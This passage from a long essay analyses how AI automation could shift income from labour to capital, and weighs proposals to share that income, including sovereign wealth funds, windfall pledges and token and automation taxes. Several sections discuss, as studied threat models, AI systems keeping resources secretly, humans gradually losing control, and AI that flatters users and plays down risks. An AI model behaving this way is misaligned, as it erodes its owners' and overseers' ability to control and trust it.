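Wages rise in both cases, but with an elasticity of 0.5 the owners earn less than before, even with four times as much capital. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that capital has not been a close substitute for labour, at least in the United States. They expect AI and robots to change this, because a robot that can hold its own hammer stays useful however many robots there are, so this limit on inequality disappears.

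### Two fortunes

Without wages, people's incomes would depend on what they own, and many own very little. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The richest 1% of American households hold 54% of the publicly traded shares that households own, and the poorer half hold 1%. Property, mostly their own homes, makes up about half of the wealth of these poorer households. Trammell and Patel expect these homes to gain little value from automation because, for example, a cheap house near Kansas City does not help anyone build or run robots.

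Differences between owners could then grow. Suppose two families each start with $1 million and have equally good AI investment advisers, so both earn 10% a year. One saves half of its income and the other saves 90%. The last column of the table shows what the thriftier family would have if it could also buy into private companies that return 13%.

| | Saves 50%, earns 10% | Saves 90%, earns 10% | Saves 90%, earns 13% |
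|---|---|---|---|
| After 50 years | $11 million | $74 million | $253 million |
| After 100 years | $132 million | $5.5 billion | $64 billion |

The higher return is plausible because young companies often grow fastest before they sell shares to the public. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and now hold 19%. Trammell and Patel attribute this to the growing value of secret technology, which small investors cannot assess. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, after years when only private investors could buy them.

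Today, a family that has spent its fortune can rebuild it through work, and new entrepreneurs keep overtaking families with inherited wealth. If AI also founds and manages companies, a family that spends its capital stays poor, and so do its children. Trammell and Patel therefore expect inheritance, and trusts that stop heirs from spending it, to matter far more.

Attitudes to risk would also affect who ends up with the wealth. Suppose an investment doubles or loses 60% in a year with equal probability. It gains 20% on average, but someone who puts all her money into it has 80% left after one good year and one bad one. If she instead invests a third of her money each year, she ends up with about 107%. Over long periods, most of the wealth would go to people who take measured risks like this.

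Poor countries would face the same difficulty as poor families. These countries have been catching up by combining imported machines with cheap labour, but cheap labour would no longer attract machines. Selling minerals and energy would not soon replace this way of catching up, because natural resources account for only about 5% of the world's income.

If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, wealth inequality would stay as it is. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises a similar argument from the blog No Set Gauge, in which everyone has equally good AI advisers and today's inequality therefore lasts forever. Most people would still own very little of the wealth, since it is already so concentrated.

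Even the less thrifty family in the table becomes 132 times richer and can buy far more, but its say over companies and governments depends more on its share of total wealth. If these two families were the only shareholders in a company, the less thrifty one's share of the votes would fall from half to 0.2% after a century in the 13% case. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi asks why anyone with plenty should mind that somebody else owns a galaxy, but he takes seriously the fear that great wealth turns into political power.

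### Could the owners' share stop rising?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that owners' share may rise a lot but doubts that it will approach 100%. People add capital only while it earns enough to replace worn-out or obsolete machines and to reward them for waiting. In the example with an elasticity of 2, the return before these costs falls from 40% towards a floor of 16% as capital accumulates.

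If savers want a 4% annual return and machines lose 10% of their value a year, capital has to earn 14% a year for saving to continue. Capital always earns more than that, so accumulation never stops and the owners' share approaches 100%. If machines lose 16% a year instead, accumulation stops when there is 36 times as much capital as today, and the owners' share is 80%. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the chips used for AI lose 30% a year. At that rate, accumulation stops at 1.8 times today's capital, and the owners' share is 47%.

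Albrecht points out that the rapid progress that makes workers easier to replace also makes last year's machines obsolete. This is a good reason not to treat a labour share of zero as inevitable. But the same progress may make new machines cheaper, which would encourage people to keep investing. Capital could also take nearly all income if machines became better value than people at every task, though Albrecht considers this extreme.

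In his intermediate case, wages triple to 180 when capital grows to 36 times today's level and output reaches 900. Workers would still lose influence relative to owners, who would receive four-fifths of all income. A tax that discourages people from adding capital would also hurt workers in this case, because they still need capital to be productive.

### Would the owners still be people?

Trammell and Patel mostly discuss how people would divide the capital among themselves. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom Zvi quotes, finds it odd that AI could become so powerful yet remain under human control and today's property law. He thinks people would more likely lose control of such an AI. If they kept control and everything became abundant, he expects that ideas about property would change too.

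AI systems might also acquire capital legally, if the law let them own it. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2024) compares future human owners of capital with European aristocrats. Before the Industrial Revolution, the aristocrats dominated politics and held most of the land, which was the main form of capital. Within one or two centuries they had lost most of their relative power, in many countries peacefully.

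New kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, earned far more than farmland. Landowners could not buy a share in everything that was growing, because founders often started with a small loan and reinvested the profits. Landowners also knew too little about the new businesses. A landlord who knew farming could charge a tenant almost everything the field produced beyond what the tenant needed to live. But he didn't know what a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the gain. Millidge expects human investors to be equally ignorant of the businesses AI systems create, and AI systems to keep part of the value.

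He argues that even a leak of 1% would eventually leave the original owners with almost nothing. How fast this happens depends on what leaks. If people lost 1% of their share in every round of investment, they would have half of it left after 69 rounds. If they instead lost only a fixed fraction of the return on their capital, and everybody reinvested everything, their share after the economy had grown G-fold would be G raised to the power of minus that fraction.

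| Part of the return that leaks | People's share after 100-fold growth | People's share after 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% |
| 10% | 63% | 40% |
| 50% | 10% | 1% |

A 1% leak of this kind would hardly matter for a very long time, while a 50% leak would matter within a few generations of fast growth. Millidge thinks established owners today probably capture less than half of new value, which would put people near the bottom row. People would still be ten times as rich after 100-fold growth. He expects living standards to rise for decades or longer while people's relative power falls.

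The comparison with the aristocracy has weaknesses. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* objects that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replies that this counts only the families that survived, and mentions the French royal family and the Ottoman caliphate. Both can be right, since nobles' descendants may be rich without holding political power.

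A more important difference is that industrialists could own their factories, while AI systems can't own anything today, so they can't accumulate wealth unless the law changes or they manage to keep resources secretly. Millidge sees little commercial reason to build AI systems that pursue long-term goals independently of people, and he wants to prevent anyone from doing so. Some of his readers doubt that companies will refrain from building them, because a system that can work steadily towards distant goals would be more useful to its owner.

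But he adds that shareholders may lose control well before they lose ownership. Someone who owns a little of every company has no reason to study any one of them, and companies run by AI would be harder to understand. So her approval could become as much of a formality as the executive's one-minute check of a coffee contract.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this worry from companies to society. It argues that people could gradually lose their influence even if no AI system tried to seize power and each did what its user asked.

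Kulveit and colleagues start from the view that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, although nothing guarantees this. People steer these institutions on purpose when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues give more weight to the fact that the institutions could not work without people. Companies make coffee because people earn wages and spend them on coffee. Governments build schools partly because they need skilled taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers who obey him. Some harmful beliefs tended to disappear because they ruined the people who held them.

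History gives some support to the idea that people are better protected when those in power depend on them. Drago and Laine's essay "The Intelligence Curse" cites research on ancient weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of charioteers could dominate the battlefield, and power became concentrated. Once iron made it possible to arm a large part of the population, power spread and economic inequality fell. But institutions can treat people very badly while depending on them, as slavery did, so dependence is at best a partial protection.

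If AI does the work, the thinking and the fighting, this protection weakens. Kulveit and colleagues infer that institutions would drift away from what people want. They also expect AI to strengthen existing bad incentives. For example, social media companies already profit from holding people's attention, and an AI that tests millions of variations could learn far more precisely how to hold it.

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, finds the economic part of this argument unconvincing. He argues that if people own the AI, they receive the money that used to be paid in wages and still decide what to buy. Most people might have little, but people as a whole would lose nothing. The stronger conclusion, that people as a whole would lose out, requires AI systems to own capital or to spend their owners' money in ways the owners would not want.

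Competition might push owners to hand their decisions to AI. Suppose one company keeps people in charge of its decisions and grows by 5% a year, while an equally large rival leaves everything to AI and grows by 8%. After fifty years, the first company is 11 times as large as it was, but its share of their combined size has fallen from half to a fifth. Kulveit and colleagues think this pressure would eventually push out everyone who resists. States face the same pressure, since a government that insisted on human officers might fear an enemy that could act faster.

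Davidson answers that competition rewards owners for handing over decisions, but not for handing over property. An owner can let her AI earn money unsupervised and still keep her right to the profits. Her control depends on whether she could change the AI's course, which might be hard if she no longer understood the business.

It is also unclear how much those who hold back would lose to competitors. Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's recent training delay, but a pause of a few weeks is weak evidence of what would happen to a company that kept people in charge for twenty years.

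The last part of the argument is that a healthy institution may not correct a failing one. Tobacco companies used their profits to influence laws and public attitudes for decades, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that gain from replacing people to do the same. Government support could create a different problem. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and citizens live on state payments, the state no longer needs the citizens' money. Payments meant to solve the economic problem would then make people more dependent on politics just as their political leverage weakened.

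### Losing influence and losing a livelihood

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than ever but play a shrinking part in what happens. They compare this to the situation of the Indigenous cultures of North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever, with new tools for art and wider circulation of traditional knowledge, but are marginal within modern states.

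In the absolute case, people struggle to obtain basic necessities even though the economy is growing. Suppose a person's income from shares doubles from $40,000 to $80,000, but AI companies bid up land and energy prices so much that the cost of her food, housing and heating rises from $20,000 to $100,000. She can no longer afford these necessities, even if films, games and medical advice cost almost nothing.

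The relative case requires only that AI-run activity grows faster than what people control. The absolute case also requires that AI-run companies compete with people for things people can't do without, and that no government steps in. Kulveit and colleagues think the relative case would be a great loss on its own, because people could no longer direct most of the world's resources towards their own ends. Someone who mainly wants a secure and comfortable life may disagree, but her comfort would depend on decisions she couldn't influence.

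### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get most of their money from sources other than their citizens' work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a future AI economy to such countries. A government funded by oil can neglect schools without losing revenue, and people who pay no taxes have less bargaining power. Oil provides about 75% of state revenue in Saudi Arabia and 30% in Norway. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average member's revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether taxes on AI companies push that share towards oil-state levels.

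Oil states have turned out very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and for decades each had a single autocratic ruler. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor.

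Eibl and Hertog (2024), in *From Rents to Welfare*, attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's rulers faced serious subversion in the 1960s and 1970s and used welfare to win people over, and statistical comparisons across many countries support this explanation. Drago and Laine expect surveillance and autonomous drones to make revolts much easier to prevent. If so, rulers would have less reason to win people over with welfare.

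Norway became rich on oil without losing its democracy. Its state fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per inhabitant. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2011) describe the country as the usual example of high growth and low inequality despite great resource wealth. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, quoted by Drago and Laine, points out that when Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable officials, working courts and a critical press. It then used those institutions to bring the oil under political control. Listhaug (2005) writes in *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* that the state took a large part in production and taxed it to guarantee itself a high income.

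Norway is one of several exceptions. Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, finds the variation among resource-rich countries more interesting than the average, and contrasts Norway and Botswana with Nigeria and Venezuela. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, go further, doubting that oil generally harms democracy and arguing that the harm is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Oil producers in Latin America became democratic after the early 1980s, as did Mexico and Indonesia at the end of the century. In some places, oil revenue may even have helped new democracies last.

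This weakens the claim that governments stop serving people as soon as they can do without their taxes. But oil removes only one of a government's reasons to care about its people, since even the richest oil state needs people to run its ministries, guard its palaces and pump the oil. If AI could do all of this, a government could depend on its people less than any oil state ever has. The evidence from oil therefore can't show that the danger is small, but it does suggest that good institutions protect people best if they exist before the money arrives.

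### What makes property secure

Even if people own the capital and governments tolerate this, their ownership consists mostly of entries in registers that states and companies keep. An entry is worth something only if courts and police will enforce it. Kulveit accuses economists who write about the future of AI of taking that enforcement for granted. In a remark that Zvi quotes, he calls the belief that private property "will always be sacred and human" the next consolation for people who no longer believe that their labour will always be valuable.

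The charge is fair against models in which each person simply has a secure fortune that grows for centuries. It is less fair to Trammell and Patel, who ask what could keep a democracy stable once labour has lost its value. They suggest that people may have power because they can destroy things, as well as because they are needed. If many people could cause serious damage, those in charge would have to give them a say.

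It would be dangerous for democracy to depend on ordinary people's ability to threaten great harm. A member of Kulveit's group objects in a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay that a biological weapon threatens people far more than it threatens a state that runs on machines. Such threats may work for a time, but they would also give the state a strong reason to watch people closely or reduce their numbers.

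Retired people are a more encouraging example. They keep their houses and pensions although they no longer work. But their property is secure partly because they can vote, and partly because workers, soldiers and judges, who are still needed, want it to be. Most of them have parents and expect to grow old themselves. If nobody were needed, human owners would have to rely on the law being very hard to change, or on AI systems having their own reasons to respect property, as Assadi hopes they will.

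### AI that acts for its owners

Much of this would change if AI systems reliably did what their owners would want on reflection. One reader of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues that the aristocrats would have kept their position if they had held 80% of the capital and 80% of all industrialists and workers had been fully devoted to enriching them. Owners with loyal AI would know as much about the new economy as anyone else, and their managers would never cheat them. This holds only if loyal systems are about as productive as disloyal ones. If loyalty slowed growth by a few percentage points a year, the numbers from the two-company example would apply again.

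Loyal AI would also make it less worrying to leave decisions to machines. Davidson thinks refusing to hand decisions to trustworthy and more competent AI could be a grave mistake. Like the shareholders of an A-corp, an owner who leaves decisions to AI keeps residual control as long as she can actually replace the AI.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that loyalty to individual users is not enough. Each company's AI could serve that company perfectly while the AIs together bid up the price of land or lobbied against the taxes that support everyone else. People already have such conflicts without AI and usually settle them through governments, so this reply depends on whether governments would still answer to the people who lose out.

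### Acting in time

Voters could respond to a gradual loss of influence before it is too late. Davidson points out that they would see it happening, whereas a sudden seizure of power might leave no time to react. They would also understand the problem better than people do now and could use AI to help solve it. Trammell and Patel add that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer have to let people keep high incomes as an incentive to work hard.

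Voters still have leverage today, because employees receive about half of national income in the United States and governments cannot yet run an army or a tax office without people. But the problem becomes most obvious when that leverage is nearly gone. If AI takes over jobs one task at a time, wages may rise for years before they collapse, so voters could see little reason to act while they still have most of their power. A country that acts alone may also lose investment to others, and Drago and Laine doubt that better tools for cooperation will arrive before AI replaces large numbers of workers. Norway's experience is a reason to set up the institutions early, even if they have little to distribute at first.

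### A few people or none

Even if voters fail to act, AI systems would not necessarily end up in control, because the leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies would still have formal authority over them. Davidson doubts that several dozen people with truthful AI advisers would compete so fiercely that they all lost everything, since they would be few enough to negotiate and would know what was coming. He guesses that everyone losing control, even though AI does what people intend, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

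The figure is only his guess, and he describes how he could be wrong. With about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, the competition might be impossible for any small group to stop. Customers might prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks. People who profited from giving AI more freedom might come to believe that its goals were as worthwhile as their own, and the more cautious owners would become a shrinking minority.

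A person with few shares would lose her influence whether a few people controlled everything or no owner could direct the AI systems, so the difference may be small for her. Which danger is likelier matters more for deciding what to do, because spreading shares and votes more widely would directly reduce the first but help much less against the second.

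## Proposals to share the income from AI capital

Sharing the income from AI more widely does not necessarily give more people control over AI. People who no longer earn wages could receive a dividend from a public fund, own shares themselves or live on tax-funded payments. Each arrangement gives them a right to income, but residual control may stay with others, as it does when an engineer holds non-voting shares. Recipients may then depend on payments that someone else can reduce or stop.

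| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | Who holds the votes | If the firm or capital moves abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund | Shareholders of AI companies, whose stakes shrink | The public, by dividend or through the state budget | The fund's managers | The fund keeps its shares, but new companies may start elsewhere |
| Personal capital accounts | Taxpayers or AI companies | Each account holder | Usually an investment manager | The holder keeps her shares |
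| Pledge to give away extreme profits | Shareholders of the companies that sign | Whoever the pledge names | Existing shareholders | The pledge doesn't bind rivals that never signed |
| Progressive capital tax | Wealthy owners | Whoever the government chooses | Existing shareholders | Revenue falls unless other countries tax too |
| Tax on AI use | AI companies and their customers | The government where customers use the AI | Existing shareholders | The tax still applies to sales in the country |

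The effect of a policy also depends on which capital it covers. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) model an economy that needs both physical capital, including chips and robots, and instructions from people or AI. Once AI can give all the essential instructions, physical capital becomes the bottleneck and its share of income rises towards 100%. They therefore expect lasting reductions in inequality only from policies that share the income from physical capital, for example by giving everyone a stake in it. A fund that held only shares in AI developers might miss much of this income. However, the model does not settle the role of market power, and a developer without close competitors could keep a large part of the income.

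### A public stake in AI companies

The most far-reaching current proposal is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June. Each company it covers would have to issue new shares until the Treasury held half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, so existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. Whenever the company later issued shares, including as pay to employees, it would have to issue the same number to the Treasury.

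The bill covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, chips, large AI models or advanced robots, so it would reach the physical capital that Growiec and colleagues consider decisive. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from the AI business. A seven-member commission, which the president would appoint with the Senate's consent, would vote the shares. Citizens would influence the commission only through the politicians they elect. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* objects that the threshold would probably include many firms besides the industry leaders, and that government directors would distort companies' decisions.

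A company could not escape the obligation simply by merging into a foreign one. It would generally still count as American if its former shareholders held more than half of the new company, or if managers ran it mainly from the United States and it did significant business there. An exception would apply if it had substantial business in its new home country. A company that handed over too few shares would owe 60% instead of 50%.

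These rules target existing American companies. A levy on existing shares can't discourage past investments, but the bill would also apply to companies that grow past the threshold later. Their founders would know in advance that they would lose half of the gain, so they might invest less, like the worker in the machine example who trained to level 5 instead of 10. Some might start their companies abroad, where the Treasury would find it much harder to collect.

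President Trump has discussed voluntary stakes instead. In June he described a plan in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). OpenAI would donate shares, and the returns could pay for a dividend to households. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a 5% stake in each leading company. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) found in August that the White House had published no details. It also warned that companies or their shareholders might challenge the Sanders bill as unconstitutional.

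Donated shares would avoid that legal dispute, but the companies would decide how much to give and on what terms. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit, which a public stake could partly provide. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that even 2% of a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion, which gives the government a financial reason to help the company grow. Voters who received a dividend would have the same reason, and might oppose safety rules that reduced their payments.

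An American fund would also pay nothing to people in other countries. Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality within a country is the same whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems take the income. A country without leading AI companies can't demand half of their shares, but it can buy some. Britain launched a £500 million fund for AI start-ups in 2026, though that is only about £7 per inhabitant.

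### What a fund could pay each person

McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, reports an estimate that the Sanders fund would be worth about $7 trillion. The bill sets the yearly payout at 5% of the fund's value, which would be $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for each of about 342 million Americans. Because the fund would hold half of the companies, the estimate implies that they are worth $14 trillion in total. The table applies the same valuation and payout rate to smaller stakes.

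| Public stake | Value of the fund | Yearly payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the Sanders bill | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,023 |
| 5%, the figure Altman floated | $700 billion | $35 billion | $102 |
| 2% | $280 billion | $14 billion | $41 |

At these rates, a fund that owned half of the companies could pay everyone $20,000 a year only if the companies were worth about $270 trillion. A dividend based on today's valuations could therefore supplement wages but not replace them. The shortfall may shrink, because companies that had taken over most human work would presumably be worth far more than they are now.

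The $1,000 figure is also optimistic for the near future. It assumes that share prices would not fall after a commission that may put workers' welfare and public safety ahead of profit gained half of the votes. If prices fell by 40%, the payment would fall to $614.

Finding the cash for payouts could be even harder. The bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell its shares, so the money would have to come mainly from company dividends. If the companies paid out 1% of their value each year, the fund would receive $70 billion, or $205 per person. The commission could press them to pay more, but they would then have less to invest.

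The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund each year, minus running costs, but Congress would still have to pass a law to do so. It could spend the money on health care, education or housing rather than payments to individuals, so the bill does not guarantee anyone a cheque.

### How Alaska's and Norway's funds have lasted

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from an oil-financed fund for more than four decades. According to figures in the Sanders bill, the dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025.

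Alaska's constitution bars politicians from spending the fund's principal without voters' approval, but it does not protect the dividend. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend roughly in half during a budget crisis, and a year later the state's supreme court ruled that residents have no automatic right to it because the legislature must approve the money each year. The fund holds about $80 billion, and the state may withdraw about 5% of its value annually, the same rate as in the Sanders bill. That is around $5,000 per resident, but in 2025 residents received only $1,000 each because most of the money went to public services.

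Alaskans own a fund that has lasted, but the dividend it pays them has not been secure. Their votes give them some protection, since candidates have fought elections over the size of the dividend, but they have to win that argument again every year.

The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states and found no sign that its dividend had reduced overall employment, although the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that residents' extra spending created local jobs, which offset any drop in how much people chose to work. If AI did those jobs, the extra spending would create less work for people, so a dividend might then reduce employment.

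Norway uses its sovereign wealth fund, worth more than $1.7 trillion, to support the state budget rather than to pay citizens directly. A guideline limits spending from the fund over time to its expected return, currently estimated at 3% a year. Three percent of the fund is about $9,000 per inhabitant and covers roughly a fifth of government spending. Parliament adopted the guideline in 2001 and could drop it by an ordinary majority, but governments of both left and right have kept it.

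Norway's sovereign wealth fund invests only abroad and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. A part of the central bank manages the fund and votes its shares, so individual Norwegians have no direct say in the companies. The fund shows that a country can collect income from foreign capital without the power to tax it, provided it has the money to buy shares. Norway had oil revenue, but a poor country with neither oil nor AI companies would first have to borrow or tax its citizens.

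### Accounts that citizens own themselves

Personal accounts are more secure than a dividend, at least while courts protect property, because a legislature can reduce a dividend in an ordinary budget, whereas taking shares from people's accounts would be confiscation. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* describes reported discussions among senior American officials about putting AI shares into "Trump Accounts", investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. The government deposits $1,000 into an account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. If the government divided the $7 trillion equally among all Americans instead of keeping it in one fund, each would own shares worth about $20,500.

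This kind of ownership gives people little control. Most such accounts hold investment funds, whose managers cast the shareholder votes. Even if people could vote directly, each would control only one 342-millionth of the public's stake.

A harder problem is that people may sell their shares. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, but many soon sold them cheaply, and ownership became concentrated in a few hands. A ban on selling would prevent this, but someone who needed money for an operation could not use her own capital. The government could let people spend the dividends but not sell the shares until retirement. It would also need to provide new shares for children born later, or the accounts would go to only one generation.

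An account could still give its owner more leverage elsewhere, because real workers are often short of money and someone with savings can hold out longer for a better offer. This helps only while employers still need her. The machine example does not show this effect because the worker there receives the income with or without a deal. The income adds the same amount to both outcomes, so it does not change how she and the partner divide the output.

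### A pledge to give away extreme profits

AI companies could promise now to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford University proposed such a promise, the windfall clause, in 2020. Signing it would cost a company very little, because the company would probably never have to pay.

A company could pledge half of any yearly profit above 1% of world output, currently about $1.2 trillion. No company has ever made that much profit in a year. If it made $2 trillion, it would give away $400 billion, or about $48 per person worldwide. If it made $1 trillion, it would give away nothing, even though it would be very powerful.

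The recipients would have no shares or votes, so what they received would depend on who could enforce the promise. The company could reduce its reported profit by reinvesting more or by moving income to a related company that never signed. A contract could forbid both, but nobody can foresee every way to reduce reported profit, and the company's managers would decide whatever the contract left open.

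OpenAI made a similar promise and later changed it. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. In 2025 it removed the cap and gave the non-profit an ordinary shareholding instead. The non-profit may gain more from these shares than from the original promise, since they have value even if returns never exceed the old cap. But a promise to give up future profits is easiest to make when the profits are remote, and investors have more reason to fight it as the profits get closer. Such a promise would be more secure if an independent body could enforce it in court and had to agree to any change.

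### Taxes on capital and on AI use

A progressive capital tax would apply to every large fortune, whether or not the owner had promised anything. Trammell and Patel, like Piketty before them, think a high global tax of this kind may become the only way to stop inequality from growing. In the earlier example of two families, one fortune grew by 5% a year and the other by 11.7%. A yearly tax of about 6% on the faster-growing fortune would stop the gap from widening, if the tax didn't change what the family saved or earned.

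A country that introduced such a tax alone would lose some of its tax base. If it taxed machines within its borders, owners could build their next data centre elsewhere, and if it taxed residents on everything they owned, the richest could leave. Taxing citizens wherever they live, as the United States does with income, would make the tax harder to escape, but people could still give up their citizenship. The recipients would gain no control over the capital, because its owners would keep their voting rights and the government would decide how to spend the revenue.

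A tax on AI use is harder to avoid by moving abroad. In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) call for research on a percentage tax on what customers pay for tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. The country where the customer uses the AI would receive the money, even if the model ran on computers abroad. That would help countries that have many users but no leading AI developers.

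Developers could misreport the number of tokens, so Irwin and colleagues want cloud providers to check it. A provider would first try to verify the count from outside the model, then fall back on average rates for that type of model, and inspect the model itself only if both methods failed. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not solved the problem of companies that run a downloaded model on their own computers, where no cloud provider could check the count.

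The tax would apply only to final customers, to avoid discouraging businesses from investing in AI. Paying every American about $1,000 would take $350 billion. To raise that much, a 10% tax would have to apply to $3.5 trillion of sales, which is more than a tenth of America's yearly output and far more than consumers now spend on AI.

Whichever tax it uses, a government has to choose between paying the revenue to people now and using it to buy them a stake in the capital. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) tests a package of a levy on AI, a robot tax, a wealth tax and measures to keep computing power in the country. If the state puts the revenue in a public fund, the package limits foreign ownership to about half of the capital. Paying tax revenue directly to households reduces inequality more at first but leaves the public with no stake. These results come from one simulation,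 but in any case a household paid entirely in cash has no claim left if a later government abolishes the tax.

### A model in which firms automate too much

These proposals share out the income after firms have decided how much to automate. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that competition pushes firms to automate too much, which harms their owners as well as their workers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all of the savings, but the worker then spends less, and most of the lost sales are other firms' sales.

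Suppose ten equal firms sell to the same market. A worker costs $100 per task and AI costs $40, so replacing her saves $60. Fitting AI into the business gets harder as a firm automates more tasks, and once it has automated half of them, the next one costs an extra $50. A displaced worker recovers 20% of her lost wage through a new job or benefits, and workers spend half of their income on these firms' goods. Each replacement therefore reduces the firms' total sales by $40.

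The firm that replaced her bears only $4 of this $40 loss, and its nine rivals bear the rest. The firm keeps automating until the extra cost of the next task reaches $56, which happens at 56% of its tasks. If the ten firms decided together, they would count the full $40 and stop at 20%. Profit per task is $2 higher at 20% than with no automation, but about $4.50 lower at 56%.

Every firm can foresee this, but none can avoid it by automating less. A firm that did so would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs and would give up its own savings. An agreement to automate less would not hold, since each firm would gain by breaking it. A monopolist would stop at 20% because it would bear the whole loss itself.

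| Policy | Share of tasks automated |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| Basic income of a fixed amount | 56% |
| Tax on profits, with the revenue paid out as a fixed sum | 56% |
| Workers receive half of all profits | 55% |
| Workers receive all profits | 53% |
| Tax of $36 on each automated task | 20% |

A fixed basic income increases every firm's sales whether or not the firm automates, so it does not change the firm's decision. A profits tax takes the same fraction either way, so the most profitable choice before tax is still the most profitable after it. Profit-sharing lets workers spend part of what automation earns, but most of that spending goes to other firms. The tax on automated tasks works because it charges each firm the $36 that it costs its rivals.

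Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* argues that the result about basic income rests on a flawed assumption. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the result does not apply to every kind of basic income. If the government paid workers a fixed fraction of actual profits, the equations would be the same as for profit-sharing. The objection is therefore right in principle, but in this example even giving workers all the profits reduces automation by only three percentage points.

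Helping displaced workers directly does more. If insurance or retraining replaced 80% of their lost wages instead of 20%, firms would automate 59% of tasks, but the level that is best for firms as a group would rise to 50%. This would remove most of the problem by making automation less harmful rather than by reducing it.

### Is the lost demand really lost?

The model counts the firms' lost revenue as a loss, but the firms produce as much as before and sell it at a lower price, so part of their loss is a gain for the customers who are still buying. The basic version of the model also assumes that owners spend none of their extra income on these goods. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas defend this assumption by arguing that rich people save additional money or spend it on luxuries, and that a maker of cheap clothing cannot quickly start building yachts.

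If owners save more, interest rates should fall until other people borrow and invest the money. Total spending then recovers, although it may go to different firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that their argument for the tax fails in an economy where this works smoothly. They think it holds when interest rates are already too close to zero to fall much further, or when displaced workers cannot borrow against future earnings. Their model does not yet include these conditions, so its main result is best read as a warning about a deep slump or a very fast wave of layoffs.

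Such a slump is not visible yet. The model predicts that profits will fall as layoffs spread, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that this would take larger and faster layoffs than have happened so far. Some companies have made large cuts. The payments company Block dismissed nearly half of its 10,000 employees in February, and its chief executive expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year. As of July, however, the Congressional Research Service saw no evidence that AI had widely disrupted the labour market.

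Bargaining may provide a better justification for an automation tax. In the machine example, an AI that earned the owner 30 replaced the worker and reduced total value by 7.5. A tax of slightly more than 5 on using the AI would have kept her in the job and avoided that loss. If the AI earned 60, the owner would pay the tax and still use it, so no value would be lost. A ban would have prevented the AI's use in both cases. This argument doesn't assume a shortage of demand, but it does assume that the two sides split their gains equally.

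The tax would be hard to apply. Officials can count the jobs a firm eliminates, but a firm that uses AI from its first day eliminates none. If the tax missed such firms, they would undercut older ones that paid it. Production could also move to countries without the tax, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination or a charge on imports. The token tax, as Irwin and colleagues design it, could not substitute for this tax because it exempts the business use of AI that replaces workers.

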